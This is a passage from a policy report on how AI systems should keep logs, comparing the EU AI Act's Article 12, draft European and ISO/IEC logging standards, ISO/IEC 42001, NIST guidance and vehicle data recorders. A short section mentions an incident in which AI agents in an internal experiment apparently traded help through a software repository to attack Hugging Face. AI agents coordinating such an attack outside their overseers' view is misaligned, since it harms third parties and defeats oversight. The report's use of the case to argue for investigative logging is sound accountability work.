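DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of prEN 18229-1, costs at least €90.50. The 56-page German and English edition of the ISO/IEC draft costs at least €105.20. A bank can easily afford the total of at least €195.70, but the price might well deter a rejected job applicant who wants to know what a screening tool should have logged.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had brought the case. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying to a standard only once the Official Journal refers to it. It argues that a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing drafting papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's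 *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, notes that the Court took no position on disclosing agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

The Commission's distinction is a reasonable reading of the ruling, but it has the awkward result that the public gains a right to see the text only after the time for changing it has passed.

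### What the European draft means by traceability and harm

Article 12 requires a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose but does not define "traceability". CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, proposes that traceability in Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose.

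A log that met this draft definition should reveal some serious faults, such as a supplier replacing the model without telling anyone, or an employer using a warehouse hiring tool to choose executives. It would also have to identify the version reliably, which investigators need for replay.

But a system can pass this test and still do harm. The tool that gave Dana a score of 61 might be the version its vendor sold, used for the purpose the vendor advertised, and still mark women down. The grid controller could have been the approved version, doing its approved job, when it cut off three districts. Investigators would want to know why, and they couldn't learn that from proof of conformity. The draft definition also assumes that an authority or the provider does the checking, so it doesn't cover checks by someone like Dana.

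The draft definition of harm is broader and covers damage to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts if it can lead to either. Interference can be economic or psychological, and it counts "irrespective of the rightsholder’s awareness". If the tool discriminated against Dana, she has been harmed under the draft's definition even if she never finds out, so a provider that follows the draft can't assess the risk of discrimination just by counting complaints.

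### Keeping logs when harm is irreversible

Draft Table 1 links the characteristics of a hazardous situation to extra logging requirements. The draft defines a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a potential source of harm. The first characteristic in the table is irreversible harm. If the harm from any situation the provider has identified is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

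This could extend retention well beyond the Act's six-month minimum. Suppose an AI system gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin every day. No single dose is dangerous, but years of high blood sugar can permanently damage the patient's eyesight. Under the draft table, the provider would have to plan for logs to be kept for years, because a doctor could not identify the damage any sooner.

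It is less clear what the draft table would do for Dana. Losing a job to someone else may be irreversible in practice, but a provider could argue that compensation would repair it. If the provider treats the harm as reversible, its logs may be gone after six months. The test also covers only the time until someone can attribute the harm, and a claimant still has to find a lawyer and file a suit after that.

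The provider has to estimate the period in advance, before anyone has been hurt. It can do this for a known medical complication but not for a harm it hasn't anticipated. The draft table applies only to situations the provider has identified.

### Classes of events

Draft clause 5.1 gives examples of events, including changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, computing resource use, security status and data quality. Draft clause 5.5 groups the events to log by purpose. The contents page published by DIN shows two classes for hazardous situations and one each for substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer. The table below uses the classes from the draft text, combining the two for hazardous situations, with invented examples.

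| Class of event in the draft | Grid controller | Screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Helps analyse a hazardous situation | A sensor repeats one value for four minutes | The tool can't read the dates on a résumé |
| Suggests a substantial modification | A supplier installs a new forecasting model | The vendor changes the language model behind the scores |
| Supports post-market monitoring | Forecasts drift away from the actual load | Women's pass rate falls from one month to the next |
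| Helps the deployer monitor the system | A controller overrides an order to disconnect | A recruiter approves a score within four seconds |

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to occur, so a frozen sensor would count as an event if its reading should have fluctuated. But somebody has to decide beforehand what to expect of the sensor, because draft clause 5.1 describes logs as recording events "according to pre-defined criteria".

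Other clauses in the draft cover the four items that Article 12 requires for remote biometric identification. The draft defines "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. That period might last seven minutes for a detective's search, or a week for a station camera that checks every passer-by against a watchlist. If a provider applied the definition literally, the required start and end times would give little indication of when the system made a particular match.

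### What the international draft adds

The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 goes further into the engineering. The ISO/IEC text sorts the triggers for logging into three groups:

- operation, which includes software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests
- automated monitoring, which includes detected attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift (a change in how well the model performs over time)
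- human oversight

The draft also defines the moments when a person or another system takes, gives up or hands over control of an AI system. A provider could use these terms to log some of what critics of Article 12 find missing, such as who was in control when a decision was made.

The draft separates required from recommended information in log entries. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what the draft would have logs record. For an error, this includes the code, message, severity and impact, as well as the system's response, such as retrying, switching to a backup, notifying the user or escalating the problem. The list also includes time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

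Those details would help an engineer repair a crashed system, but many harmful decisions involve no error that software can detect. Dana's score of 61 would have no error code, so the useful entries in her case would come from the triggers for ordinary requests and outcomes.

Some of the draft's wording is weaker than an investigator would like. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft says entries "should be timestamped", and their order should match the order of events where technically feasible. A timestamp shall be as accurate as the type of event and the system's purpose require, so two neighbouring grid companies could both meet this requirement even if their clocks showed different times.

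The draft requires links between log entries only if they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider that saw no risk in two agents exchanging information could leave their entries unlinked.

Access to the logs depends on what the draft calls a governance scheme, an officially adopted set of rules for managing the system. VDE says these schemes determine who can read, write or delete logs. A third party can have access only if it has the necessary permissions and can guarantee that it will store the logs securely, keep them confidential and delete them when it no longer needs them.

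These conditions are sensible for a contractor but harder for someone like Dana to meet, because she would first need permission from the organisation she was complaining about. The draft has separate rules for "AI users", but it defines them as those who use AI products or services, which in her case means the employer. It does mention "user redress" as one possible objective of logging. Authorities and courts would not depend on the draft for access, since a voluntary standard can't limit their legal powers.

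### How the two fit together

The European draft lists the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, among its normative references, so some or all of that standard's content becomes part of the European draft's requirements. It also lists two other European standards, on risk management and quality management. A provider that wants the legal presumption for its logs may therefore need to buy and follow four documents.

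Smith, who works on AI standards, traces this arrangement to the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. The international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the Act and contains the annex that the presumption depends on. This saves companies from building one logging system for Europe and another for everywhere else. It also leaves it unclear whether a reference to the European standard in the Official Journal would entitle people to read the international one.

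Neither document has the force of a harmonised standard. Voting on the ISO/IEC draft closed on February 11, 2026, and a final draft, whose wording may differ from the November 2025 text, followed in the spring. Germany's project page for the standard still refers to that final draft. prEN 18229-1 is at an earlier stage. The Serbian standards institute's entry for it, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), lists an enquiry that opened on May 28 and was due to close on July 27.

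CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standards catalogue now lists May 30, 2027 as the publication date for CEN's logging standard and June 14, 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. The first logging duties begin on December 2, 2027. If the catalogue is right, the Commission will have about six months to review the text and publish a reference to it, and providers will have to build their logging systems in the same period.

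### Spain's interim guide

Providers that can't wait for the final standards can use a record-keeping guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI. The agency developed the guide with companies in a regulatory pilot. It is not legally binding, and the agency plans to update it as the standards and the law change.

The guide is more concrete than the Act. It lists 19 kinds of information that records often contain, including the time of each action, the model's version and settings, the source of the input data, the outputs, and relationships with other records. But it doesn't require records to contain any of them.

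Its worked examples show how detailed a good log could be. For an insulin system, it suggests recording every dose with the patient's blood glucose before and after. For a tool that recommends employees for promotion, it suggests recording each candidate's profile and scores, the assessors' comments, who took each action, and the justification for the final decision. Dana could learn a great deal from a log like that. An example about workplace face recognition includes the system's confidence in a match, which is not on Article 12's list for biometric systems.

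The guide's method is close to that of the two drafts. The provider first lists the risks and the measures for dealing with them, then decides whether each measure needs a logged event as evidence.

### Who chooses the events

Put together, the Act and the two drafts turn a legal purpose into log entries in five steps. For the grid controller they would look like this, with everything after the first step resting on draft text:

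1. Article 12 requires logging that helps identify situations in which the system may present a risk.
2. The provider lists hazardous situations, such as wrongly cutting power to a district with a hospital.
3. It uses the European draft's Table 1 to work out how much traceability those situations call for.
4. It selects events from the European draft's classes, such as a sensor that stops changing.
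5. It applies the ISO/IEC draft to decide what triggers an entry, how often to record and what each entry contains, and it justifies its choices.

The provider makes every decision after the first step. If it overlooks frozen sensors in step 2, no later step will correct the omission.

This may cause trouble when the Commission reviews the European draft. The Commission's checklist calls for standards clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, with requirements that concern the product and not the company. Yet under draft clause 5.2.2, the provider must "determine the level (extent/degree) of traceability" that suits the system's purpose. CEN could answer that a choice based on a documented risk assessment isn't arbitrary. Even so, an authority would have no fixed list to check a provider's log against.

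The main check on this freedom is that the provider must justify its selection. Under draft clause 5.8 of the ISO/IEC text, the provider must also justify, where applicable, the accuracy of timestamps and any limits due to storage, processing power or privacy, and specify what happens when the log's memory is full.

These explanations could be valuable evidence. If a provider left out sensor readings because of storage costs, an authority could point out how little space they need. A lawyer could show that the company had considered a danger and decided against recording it. A poor justification would also weaken the protection a provider gets from the presumption of conformity, because the provider wouldn't have properly followed the standard. But usually nobody outside the company will examine the justification before the product goes on sale.

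### An event nobody foresaw

The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges in its introduction that real-world needs "often emerge only after deployment", and that an event's relevance can shift as users, operating conditions or interactions with other AI systems change.

The European draft makes some allowance for this. A note to one definition recognises that a provider may not have identified a risk before selling the system, and clause 5.3.2 deals with continual reassessment of the events to log. If investigators managed to explain the blackout without the sensor data, the grid provider would presumably add frozen sensors to its list, which would help with the next blackout.

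Routine entries protect better against unforeseen problems. A detector for attacks or model drift finds only the kinds of problem its designers anticipated, but analysts can use a log of every request and outcome to investigate questions nobody had thought of when the system was built. If Dana's vendor keeps every application and score, an analyst could discover two years later that the tool penalises people who took time off to care for a relative, something they couldn't learn from a log of only errors and alarms.

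The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the method, although neither standard would have applied because OpenAI's internal experiment was not a high-risk product. A risk assessment at the start of that year would probably not have listed agents trading help through a software repository as an event to log. METR could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI had kept full transcripts of the runs and the contents of the message board, whether or not anyone had expected them to matter.

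A provider could guard against the unexpected by keeping everything for a short time, as Ezell and colleagues propose for AI agents, and then choosing which events to store for longer. For the grid controller, a week of every sensor reading would take up about 196 gigabytes. The ISO/IEC draft allows this continuous logging but leaves the provider to decide whether the risk justifies it. If the provider decides against it, investigators may be unable to tell what caused the blackout, even if the provider has documented good reasons for not keeping the sensor readings.

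## ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework: the organisation chooses

Article 12 and its draft standards let the provider choose which events to log, but the law requires the provider to choose. Two widely used texts on AI governance, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard published in December 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance, published the framework the same year. A company that adopts either one largely decides what its AI systems will record.

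### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. An organisation following such a standard sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, checks results and corrects problems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, so a small business using a chatbot could hold the same certificate as a frontier developer.

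That certificate covers how the organisation governs AI, not whether a particular system is accurate, fair or safe. If the vendor of the tool that rejected Dana were certified, she would know that it had a process for assessing the tool's risks, but not how the tool treats women.

The organisation also decides which parts of itself the certificate covers. A developer could certify the division that runs its commercial chatbot and leave out its research division. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal research test, so a certificate with that scope would not have covered it. Anyone relying on a certificate should ask to see its scope, which the organisation has to document.

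### Documented information

Clause 7.5 of the standard governs "documented information", which covers both plans and evidence of results. An organisation must keep whatever documents the standard specifically requires, plus any others it considers necessary for its management system. The required documents include:

- the AI policy, the objectives and the scope
- the results of risk assessments, risk treatments and impact assessments
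- the results of monitoring, internal audits and management reviews
- any failure to meet a requirement, and what the organisation did about it

Designated managers must also approve the plan for treating risks and accept whatever risk remains.

These documents could be very useful in a catastrophic-risk investigation because they help show what staff knew and decided. Suppose the grid controller's provider had recorded frozen sensors as a hazard in March and a manager had accepted the risk. An investigator could learn from that record that the blackout was foreseeable, which the sensor readings alone would not reveal.

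Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to address storage, access, version control, retention and disposal of its documents, and to protect them against problems such as loss of integrity. It sets no retention period, so the organisation could keep its risk assessments for one year or for ten. The organisation also decides which outsiders may see the results of an impact assessment.

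### The control on event logs

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risk. Only one of them, A.6.2.8, is specifically about event logs. An organisation that applies it must decide at which stages of a system's life to enable logging, and must enable it "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". The control does not specify what the logs must contain.

According to Annex B, logs can include the date and time of each use, the data on which the system operates, and outputs outside the system's intended range. The frozen sensor reading would be recorded if the grid provider logged the data its system operated on. Dana's score was an ordinary result, so a vendor that logged only out-of-range outputs would not record it. Annex B also advises keeping logs for as long as the intended use requires, within the organisation's retention policies and any legal requirements.

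A company can also exclude the control. Under clause 6.1.3, it compares its own controls with those in Annex A and produces a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and excluded. An invented extract might look like this:

| System | A.6.2.8 applied? | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé-screening tool | Yes | Needed to investigate complaints; EU customers will need logs |
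| Internal meeting summariser | No | Low risk; no law requires logs |

This statement could be useful evidence, like the justifications that the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for. ISO/IEC 42001 gives two examples of acceptable reasons for excluding a control: it is unnecessary according to the risk assessment, or outside rules don't require it. Once Article 12 applies to a provider's system, the provider can't honestly give the second reason.

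However, Annex B expressly excuses a company that includes the control from justifying which parts of the guidance it follows. A vendor could list A.6.2.8 as applied, log only crashes, and never explain why it left out applications and scores. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft would at least require an explanation. Lecture slides on the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001* describe the life-cycle controls as leaving "many details undefined", and the control on logs is a good example.

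A.6.2.8 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, though readers of secondary sources might think it does. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into checks an assessor could carry out. One check is for detailed, tamper-evident logs, for which the paper cites the guidance to A.6.2.8 and a manual from ISACA, an association of IT auditors. The guidance contains nothing about tampering, so the tamper-evidence requirement presumably comes from the manual. Clause 7.5's general duty to protect documents might cover logs, but probably only if the company counts them among the documents its management system needs.

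Other voluntary texts are more specific about what to log. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, lists minimum events to consider, including changes to users' access rights, the training of a new model version, and, where data protection allows, users' queries with the resulting outputs. The list also includes starting, stopping and pausing the log itself. Without those entries, an investigator can't tell whether a gap in the log means that nothing happened or that logging was off. *Agentic process evidence* contrasts ISO/IEC 42001, under which adopters select their controls, with the OWASP standard, which calls for logging AI interactions "with session context and AI-specific telemetry".

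### What a certification auditor checks

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to private certification bodies. In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that audit AI management systems. A certification audit normally has two stages. The auditor first reads the main documents, including the scope, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability, and then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does what the documents describe. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

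If a vendor's statement included A.6.2.8, an auditor would ask which systems it covered and look for evidence that logging was on while they were in use. The auditor could also challenge an implausible reason for excluding the control. But the auditor would have little basis for criticising a log that omitted applicants' scores, since the standard doesn't require anyone to record them.

The organisation must also audit itself at planned intervals, using auditors who can be objective, and report the results to managers. An internal auditor could pick ten old decisions and try to reconstruct each one from the logs. This would take perhaps a day and would expose most of the gaps that Dana's lawyer would otherwise find. The standard allows such a test but does not require it.

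### A European standard without a legal presumption

ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard on March 13, 2026. CEN's draft, *Information technology*, had entered the enquiry stage only in November 2025. The process was far quicker than the work on the AI Act's own logging standard because the committee had no new text to write. The European edition reproduces ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) "without any modification".

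National standards bodies were obliged to adopt that text and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own by September 2026, but companies remain free to ignore the standard. EVS, Estonia's standards body, says the standard "does not replace laws or regulations".

Adoption also doesn't create a presumption that a certified company complies with the AI Act. For that, the Commission would have to cite the standard in the Official Journal. The contents list of the European edition also shows no annex matching the standard's clauses to the Act's articles. The standard predates the final Act and has a different scope. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. An organisation that follows the standard must consider consequences for individuals and societies, but sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

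Buscemi and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 42001 as process-oriented and say it lacks procedures for verifying compliance with the Act. They expect the presumption of conformity to come from standards written for the Act, such as those on quality management and risk management.

Certification should still save a provider some work, since the provider can reuse its impact assessments, division of responsibilities and document control system. But if an authority found the grid controller's log too sparse, the provider would have to defend the log's contents, and the certificate would be weak evidence that they were sufficient.

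### NIST's four functions

The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes NIST's framework as non-binding and voluntary. NIST does not certify companies against it. The framework consists of outcomes for an organisation to work towards, grouped under four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture.
- Map covers what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might affect.
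- Measure covers testing the system and tracking its risks.
- Manage covers deciding which risks to deal with and responding to incidents.

The following outcomes have the most bearing on records:

| Outcome | What the organisation should achieve |
|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Plan regular reviews of its risk management, with clear roles |
| Govern 4.2 | Document the risks and potential impacts of its AI |
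| Govern 4.3 | Have practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitor how the system and its components behave in use |
| Measure 3.3 | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes |
| Manage 4.3 | Tell affected people about incidents and errors, and document the response |

None of these outcomes specifies a log field or a retention period. A company could arguably achieve Measure 2.4 by having an employee watch a live dashboard that stores nothing. Manage 4.3 should produce a record of how the company responded to an incident, but the quality of that record depends on what the system had already logged.

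NIST has also published a crosswalk, a table matching the framework's outcomes to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Under Measure, it matches the guidance on event logs to three outcomes, which concern monitoring a system in use, evaluating its safety and tracking risks that are hard to measure. It does not match that guidance to Measure 3.3, on appeals, or to Govern 4.3, on identifying incidents, although it lists nine other parts of the standard under Govern 4.3. The crosswalk is only a guide, and its compilers may not have weighed every pairing. Still, the choices are consistent with treating logs as a tool for the company's engineers rather than as the evidence Dana would need for an appeal.

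### What a security log must contain

NIST has written much more exact logging rules for computer security. Its catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, has a whole family of controls on audit records. Under control AU-2, an organisation selects the types of event to log and explains why they are adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. Control AU-3 then specifies six things that each record must establish. The lender's agent that looked up a credit file provides an example:

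| Required by AU-3 | Lender's agent |
|---|---|
| What type of event occurred | A credit-file lookup |
| When it occurred | November 3, 2026, 14:22:07 UTC |
| Where it occurred | The lender's tool gateway |
| The source of the event | The loan agent |
| The outcome | Three items found |
| The identity of the people or things involved | Applicant 48213, and the agent's own account |

Other controls in the family cover accurate timestamps, protection against unauthorised changes and deletion, and retention, although the organisation still chooses the retention period.

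With records like these, METR wouldn't have had to estimate when each agent had acted. But AU-3 doesn't mention the model version, the instructions or the model's reasoning. It comes from a discipline in which investigators mostly ask who did what to which file. An investigator of an AI system often knows that already and wants to know why the system did it. An organisation can add further fields under a related control, but it again chooses whether to do so.

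### Overlays, agents and an unfinished revision

NIST adapts SP 800-53 to a particular technology through overlays, which select controls and add detail for that setting. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including generative AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents. An overlay for agents would be the natural place to require logs to record the model version, the approver of a sensitive action, and an identifier linking each action to the rest of the run. AU-3 lacks these fields, which investigators of agent incidents have needed most.

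NIST's other publications on AI are less specific about logs. Its generative AI profile, from July 2024, applies the risk framework to systems such as chatbots and describes 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. It encourages organisations to log and analyse incidents so that they can share information about them, but it doesn't specify what an incident log should contain. NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity, which KPMG (2026) describes as a voluntary extension of NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

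In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency argues that the proof supports securing AI systems by continuously monitoring and updating them. If that is right, testing before release will not be enough, and companies will depend more on records of systems in use.

On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, open for comment until December 18. The draft calls the systems it covers "Super Intelligence (SI)". It is about vocabulary, and a shared vocabulary would help investigators compare logs from different companies. If one company logs an attack as "prompt injection" and another logs the same attack as "unusual input", an investigator may miss the connection.

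*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) was still the current version in August 2026, though NIST says on the framework's web page that a revision is in progress. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but none of those instructions concerns logging.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

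Governments can make a voluntary text binding by requiring the companies they buy from to follow it. SP 800-53 is compulsory for most US federal information systems, and cloud companies that sell to federal agencies generally have to meet a selection of its controls through the FedRAMP authorisation programme. A company that builds an AU-3 log for its government customers may well give its private customers the same log, because maintaining two systems costs more than one.

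Private contracts can have a similar effect, depending on what they require. Dana's employer could require its vendor to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or to keep every application, score and version number for four years. The second requirement would help Dana far more, but the two also work well together. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must identify what its customers and other interested parties require, decide which of those requirements to address through its management system, and commit to meeting the requirements that apply. Once the vendor has promised to keep these records for four years, a certification auditor has a specific commitment to check.

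Some state laws give companies a legal defence if they follow a framework. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's repealed 2024 law would have offered a comparable defence. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as SP 800-53.

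How far these defences encourage record-keeping depends on the document they refer to. An Ohio company that relies on SP 800-53 has a reason to log all six items in AU-3. A Texas company that relies on the generative AI profile has a reason to document its risk management, but no particular reason to keep a claimant's inputs and outputs. Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so when NIST revises the profile, it changes what companies must do to earn a defence under state law.

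A framework can influence companies even when no contract or statute requires them to follow it. KPMG expects that regulators may use the cybersecurity profile to judge whether a company took proper care. A company that ignored a well-known framework could then have to explain why, though ignoring a preliminary draft would be easier to justify than ignoring an established catalogue such as SP 800-53.

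### How record-keeping changes an organisation

Certificates and contracts can lead a company to keep more records, but they don't ensure that the records are accurate. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues studied how organisations change when they have to document their algorithmic systems. They drew on the computer scientist Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that an organisation has to reorganise an activity before computers can track it. Somebody divides the work into units a computer can record, staff adapt to those units, and managers use the resulting data to adjust the work again.

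Chappidi and colleagues illustrate this with office attendance. Employers counted how often staff tapped their badges at the door, so some employees tapped in and soon left. Amazon responded by setting a minimum visit of two hours. The same could happen with records of human review. If a regulator treated four seconds on a candidate's file as proof of a careless review, recruiters could leave each file open for two minutes while they did something else.

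For their survey, the researchers recruited 400 people with software development experience through the online platform Prolific, then screened them for experience working with or managing algorithmic systems until they had 100 full responses, from 21 countries. Most respondents had five years' experience or less.

Record-keeping was already common. Of the 100 respondents, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47 said it also kept some records by hand. The reasons were mostly internal:

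| Reason for keeping records | Respondents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Monitor or improve the system's performance | 74 |
| Verify correct operation or find faults | 65 |
| Provide support | 53 |
| Verify appropriate use | 51 |
| Monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| Comply with laws and regulations | 31 |

More respondents therefore reported using records to monitor staff than to comply with the law. This may partly explain why twenty-three said that employees had tried to avoid or resist record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. An auditor who sampled the records at the time would have found them in order. A tamper-evident log of every change would have exposed the manipulation if somebody had checked it later.

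Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change an improvement. Some said colleagues had become more careful and thorough, while others said colleagues had become less active or even depressed. Sixteen said their organisation had to record information it would rather not record, and 15 said it failed to record information it should record or would prefer to have.

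That last figure measures only how satisfied people inside the organisation were. Only 11 respondents said an outsider had queried or challenged their records, so most of these organisations had probably never had to answer a question like Dana's. The survey is also small, relies on what volunteers reported about their employers, and covers algorithmic systems in general, so its percentages may not hold for AI companies or for companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The examples of evasion still show how a record can pass an audit and be false.

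### Two certified vendors

Suppose two vendors sell résumé-screening tools, and both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Logged for each application | The data extracted, the score, the tool's version and the recruiter's actions | The time of use and any error |
| Retention period | Four years | 90 days |
| Reason given for applying A.6.2.8 | Investigating complaints | Keeping the service running |

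Both vendors could pass the audit. If Dana's employer uses Vendor A, she has a good chance of finding out about the wrong employment date. If it uses Vendor B, the log probably contains nothing about her score, and the log will be gone before she finds a lawyer. Her employer's duty to keep records in California would help only with what the employer itself had received.

Differences between companies' records matter even more when an investigator has to combine them. Suppose ten vendors build their tools on the same language model, and a regulator suspects that an update to the model lowered women's scores. The regulator would need each vendor's scores before and after the update, and the date each vendor installed it. If only three had logged version numbers, the regulator could study those three but could not tell whether the other seven had the same problem.

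The arguments for keeping Article 12 flexible apply even more strongly to a standard meant for every organisation, because a bakery shouldn't have to keep the same records as a grid operator.

But these are mostly arguments against prescribing which events to log. SP 800-53 leaves that choice to the organisation and still requires the same six items in every record, across very different federal systems. ISO/IEC 42001 could do the same. A company that applied A.6.2.8 would still choose its events, but each entry would have a few fixed fields, such as the time, the system's version and the outcome. The company would also have to justify its choice of events and its retention period in the statement of applicability, which auditors already read. For the bakery, this would add a few lines to a log that its chatbot supplier probably keeps already.

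## Vehicles, aircraft and medical devices: records for accident investigators

Vehicle and aviation regulators often specify which measurements a recorder must store, how often it must take them and how long a period they must cover. ISO/IEC 42001 and most of Article 12 leave these decisions to the company.

### Twenty seconds before a crash

An event data recorder is a memory device, usually inside the module that controls a car's airbags. It continually overwrites a short buffer of measurements and saves them only when a crash or similar event passes a set threshold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, standardised these recorders in 2006. Its rule requires every recorder it covers to store 15 items, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024). Most concern the impact itself, such as the change in speed, the driver's seat belt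 status and the timing of the airbags. Three record the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle, and whether the brake was on in the approach to the crash.

Manufacturers may store other items, such as steering, but must use the rule's format. The data must survive standard crash tests, and the manufacturer must ensure that a tool for downloading it is commercially available. Investigators therefore don't need the company to interpret the file.

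The original rule required five seconds of data before a crash, with two samples a second. Congress ordered a study of whether that was enough, and researchers at Virginia Tech carried it out. They first examined crash records and found that five seconds missed the start of evasive steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used recordings of everyday driving to measure how long drivers' actions before a crash or near-crash lasted. Twenty seconds covered 90 percent of all cases, and 12.3 seconds covered 90 percent of those outside intersections.

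NHTSA adopted the longer period in December 2024 and raised the sampling rate. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, the difference looks like this:

| | 2006 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the crash | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Samples per second | 2 | 10 |
| Samples of each item | 11 | 201 |
| Distance covered | About 69 metres | About 278 metres |
| Distance between samples | About 7 metres | About 1.4 metres |

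The longer record can show that a driver rolled through a stop sign, and the higher sampling rate can capture a brief press of the wrong pedal.

SAE International, an engineering association, objected that the study had measured what drivers did rather than what caused crashes, and that the cars studied lacked modern safety features. NHTSA answered that driver error is often the cause. Manufacturers also complained about memory and backup power. GM estimated that each of its crash records would grow from about 720 bytes to 8,260, but it assumed that 46 items would be recorded at the new rate. NHTSA calculated that the three required items needed only about 570 more bytes.

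The manufacturers still won a delay. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) moves the first deadline, when a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply, from September 2027 to September 2028. The last deadline is now September 2031 for large manufacturers and 2032 for small ones. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary because the change needed little new software or memory. NHTSA's own estimate of $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder supports the group on cost.

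NHTSA had limited leverage because its rule applies only to cars that have a recorder, and no federal rule requires one. About 99.5 percent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had one anyway. A trade association warned that manufacturers might switch off recorders they couldn't redesign in time, and NHTSA concluded that a slower timetable was better than losing the data.

A larger gap is that the required list doesn't include whether a driver-assistance system was on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, told NHTSA that understanding crashes involving such systems would take more data than the rule requires. NHTSA agreed that more items might help but considered them outside the scope of its rulemaking.

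### Who was driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, addresses that gap for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. Each such car must have a data storage system for automated driving. The system records when control of the car changed, or should have changed, with entries for:

- activation and deactivation, including whether the driver used a switch or overrode the system by steering, braking or accelerating
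- a demand that the driver take over, and the reason for it, such as a system failure or an empty seat
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because the driver hasn't responded
- a detected collision, and the signal that triggers the event data recorder
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle

Each entry must have a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where relevant, a reason. The stored data must also identify the software version. An invented record of one drive could look like this:

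```
2026-11-03  08:14:02  system activated
2026-11-03  08:31:40  takeover demand: unplanned event
2026-11-03  08:31:45  deactivated: driver steered
2026-11-03  08:31:47  collision detected; crash recorder triggered
```

The driver had control for the last two seconds, but the system had been driving until then and had given five seconds' warning. A court could reasonably blame either or both. Without the second and third lines, the manufacturer could say, accurately but misleadingly, that a human was driving at impact.

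These entries work best alongside an event data recorder, which can show how hard the driver braked, while the entries show who was in control. A separate UN rule for those recorders, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the car's location and identity and the date and time of the event. Investigators can use the timestamped trigger signal to match the two records.

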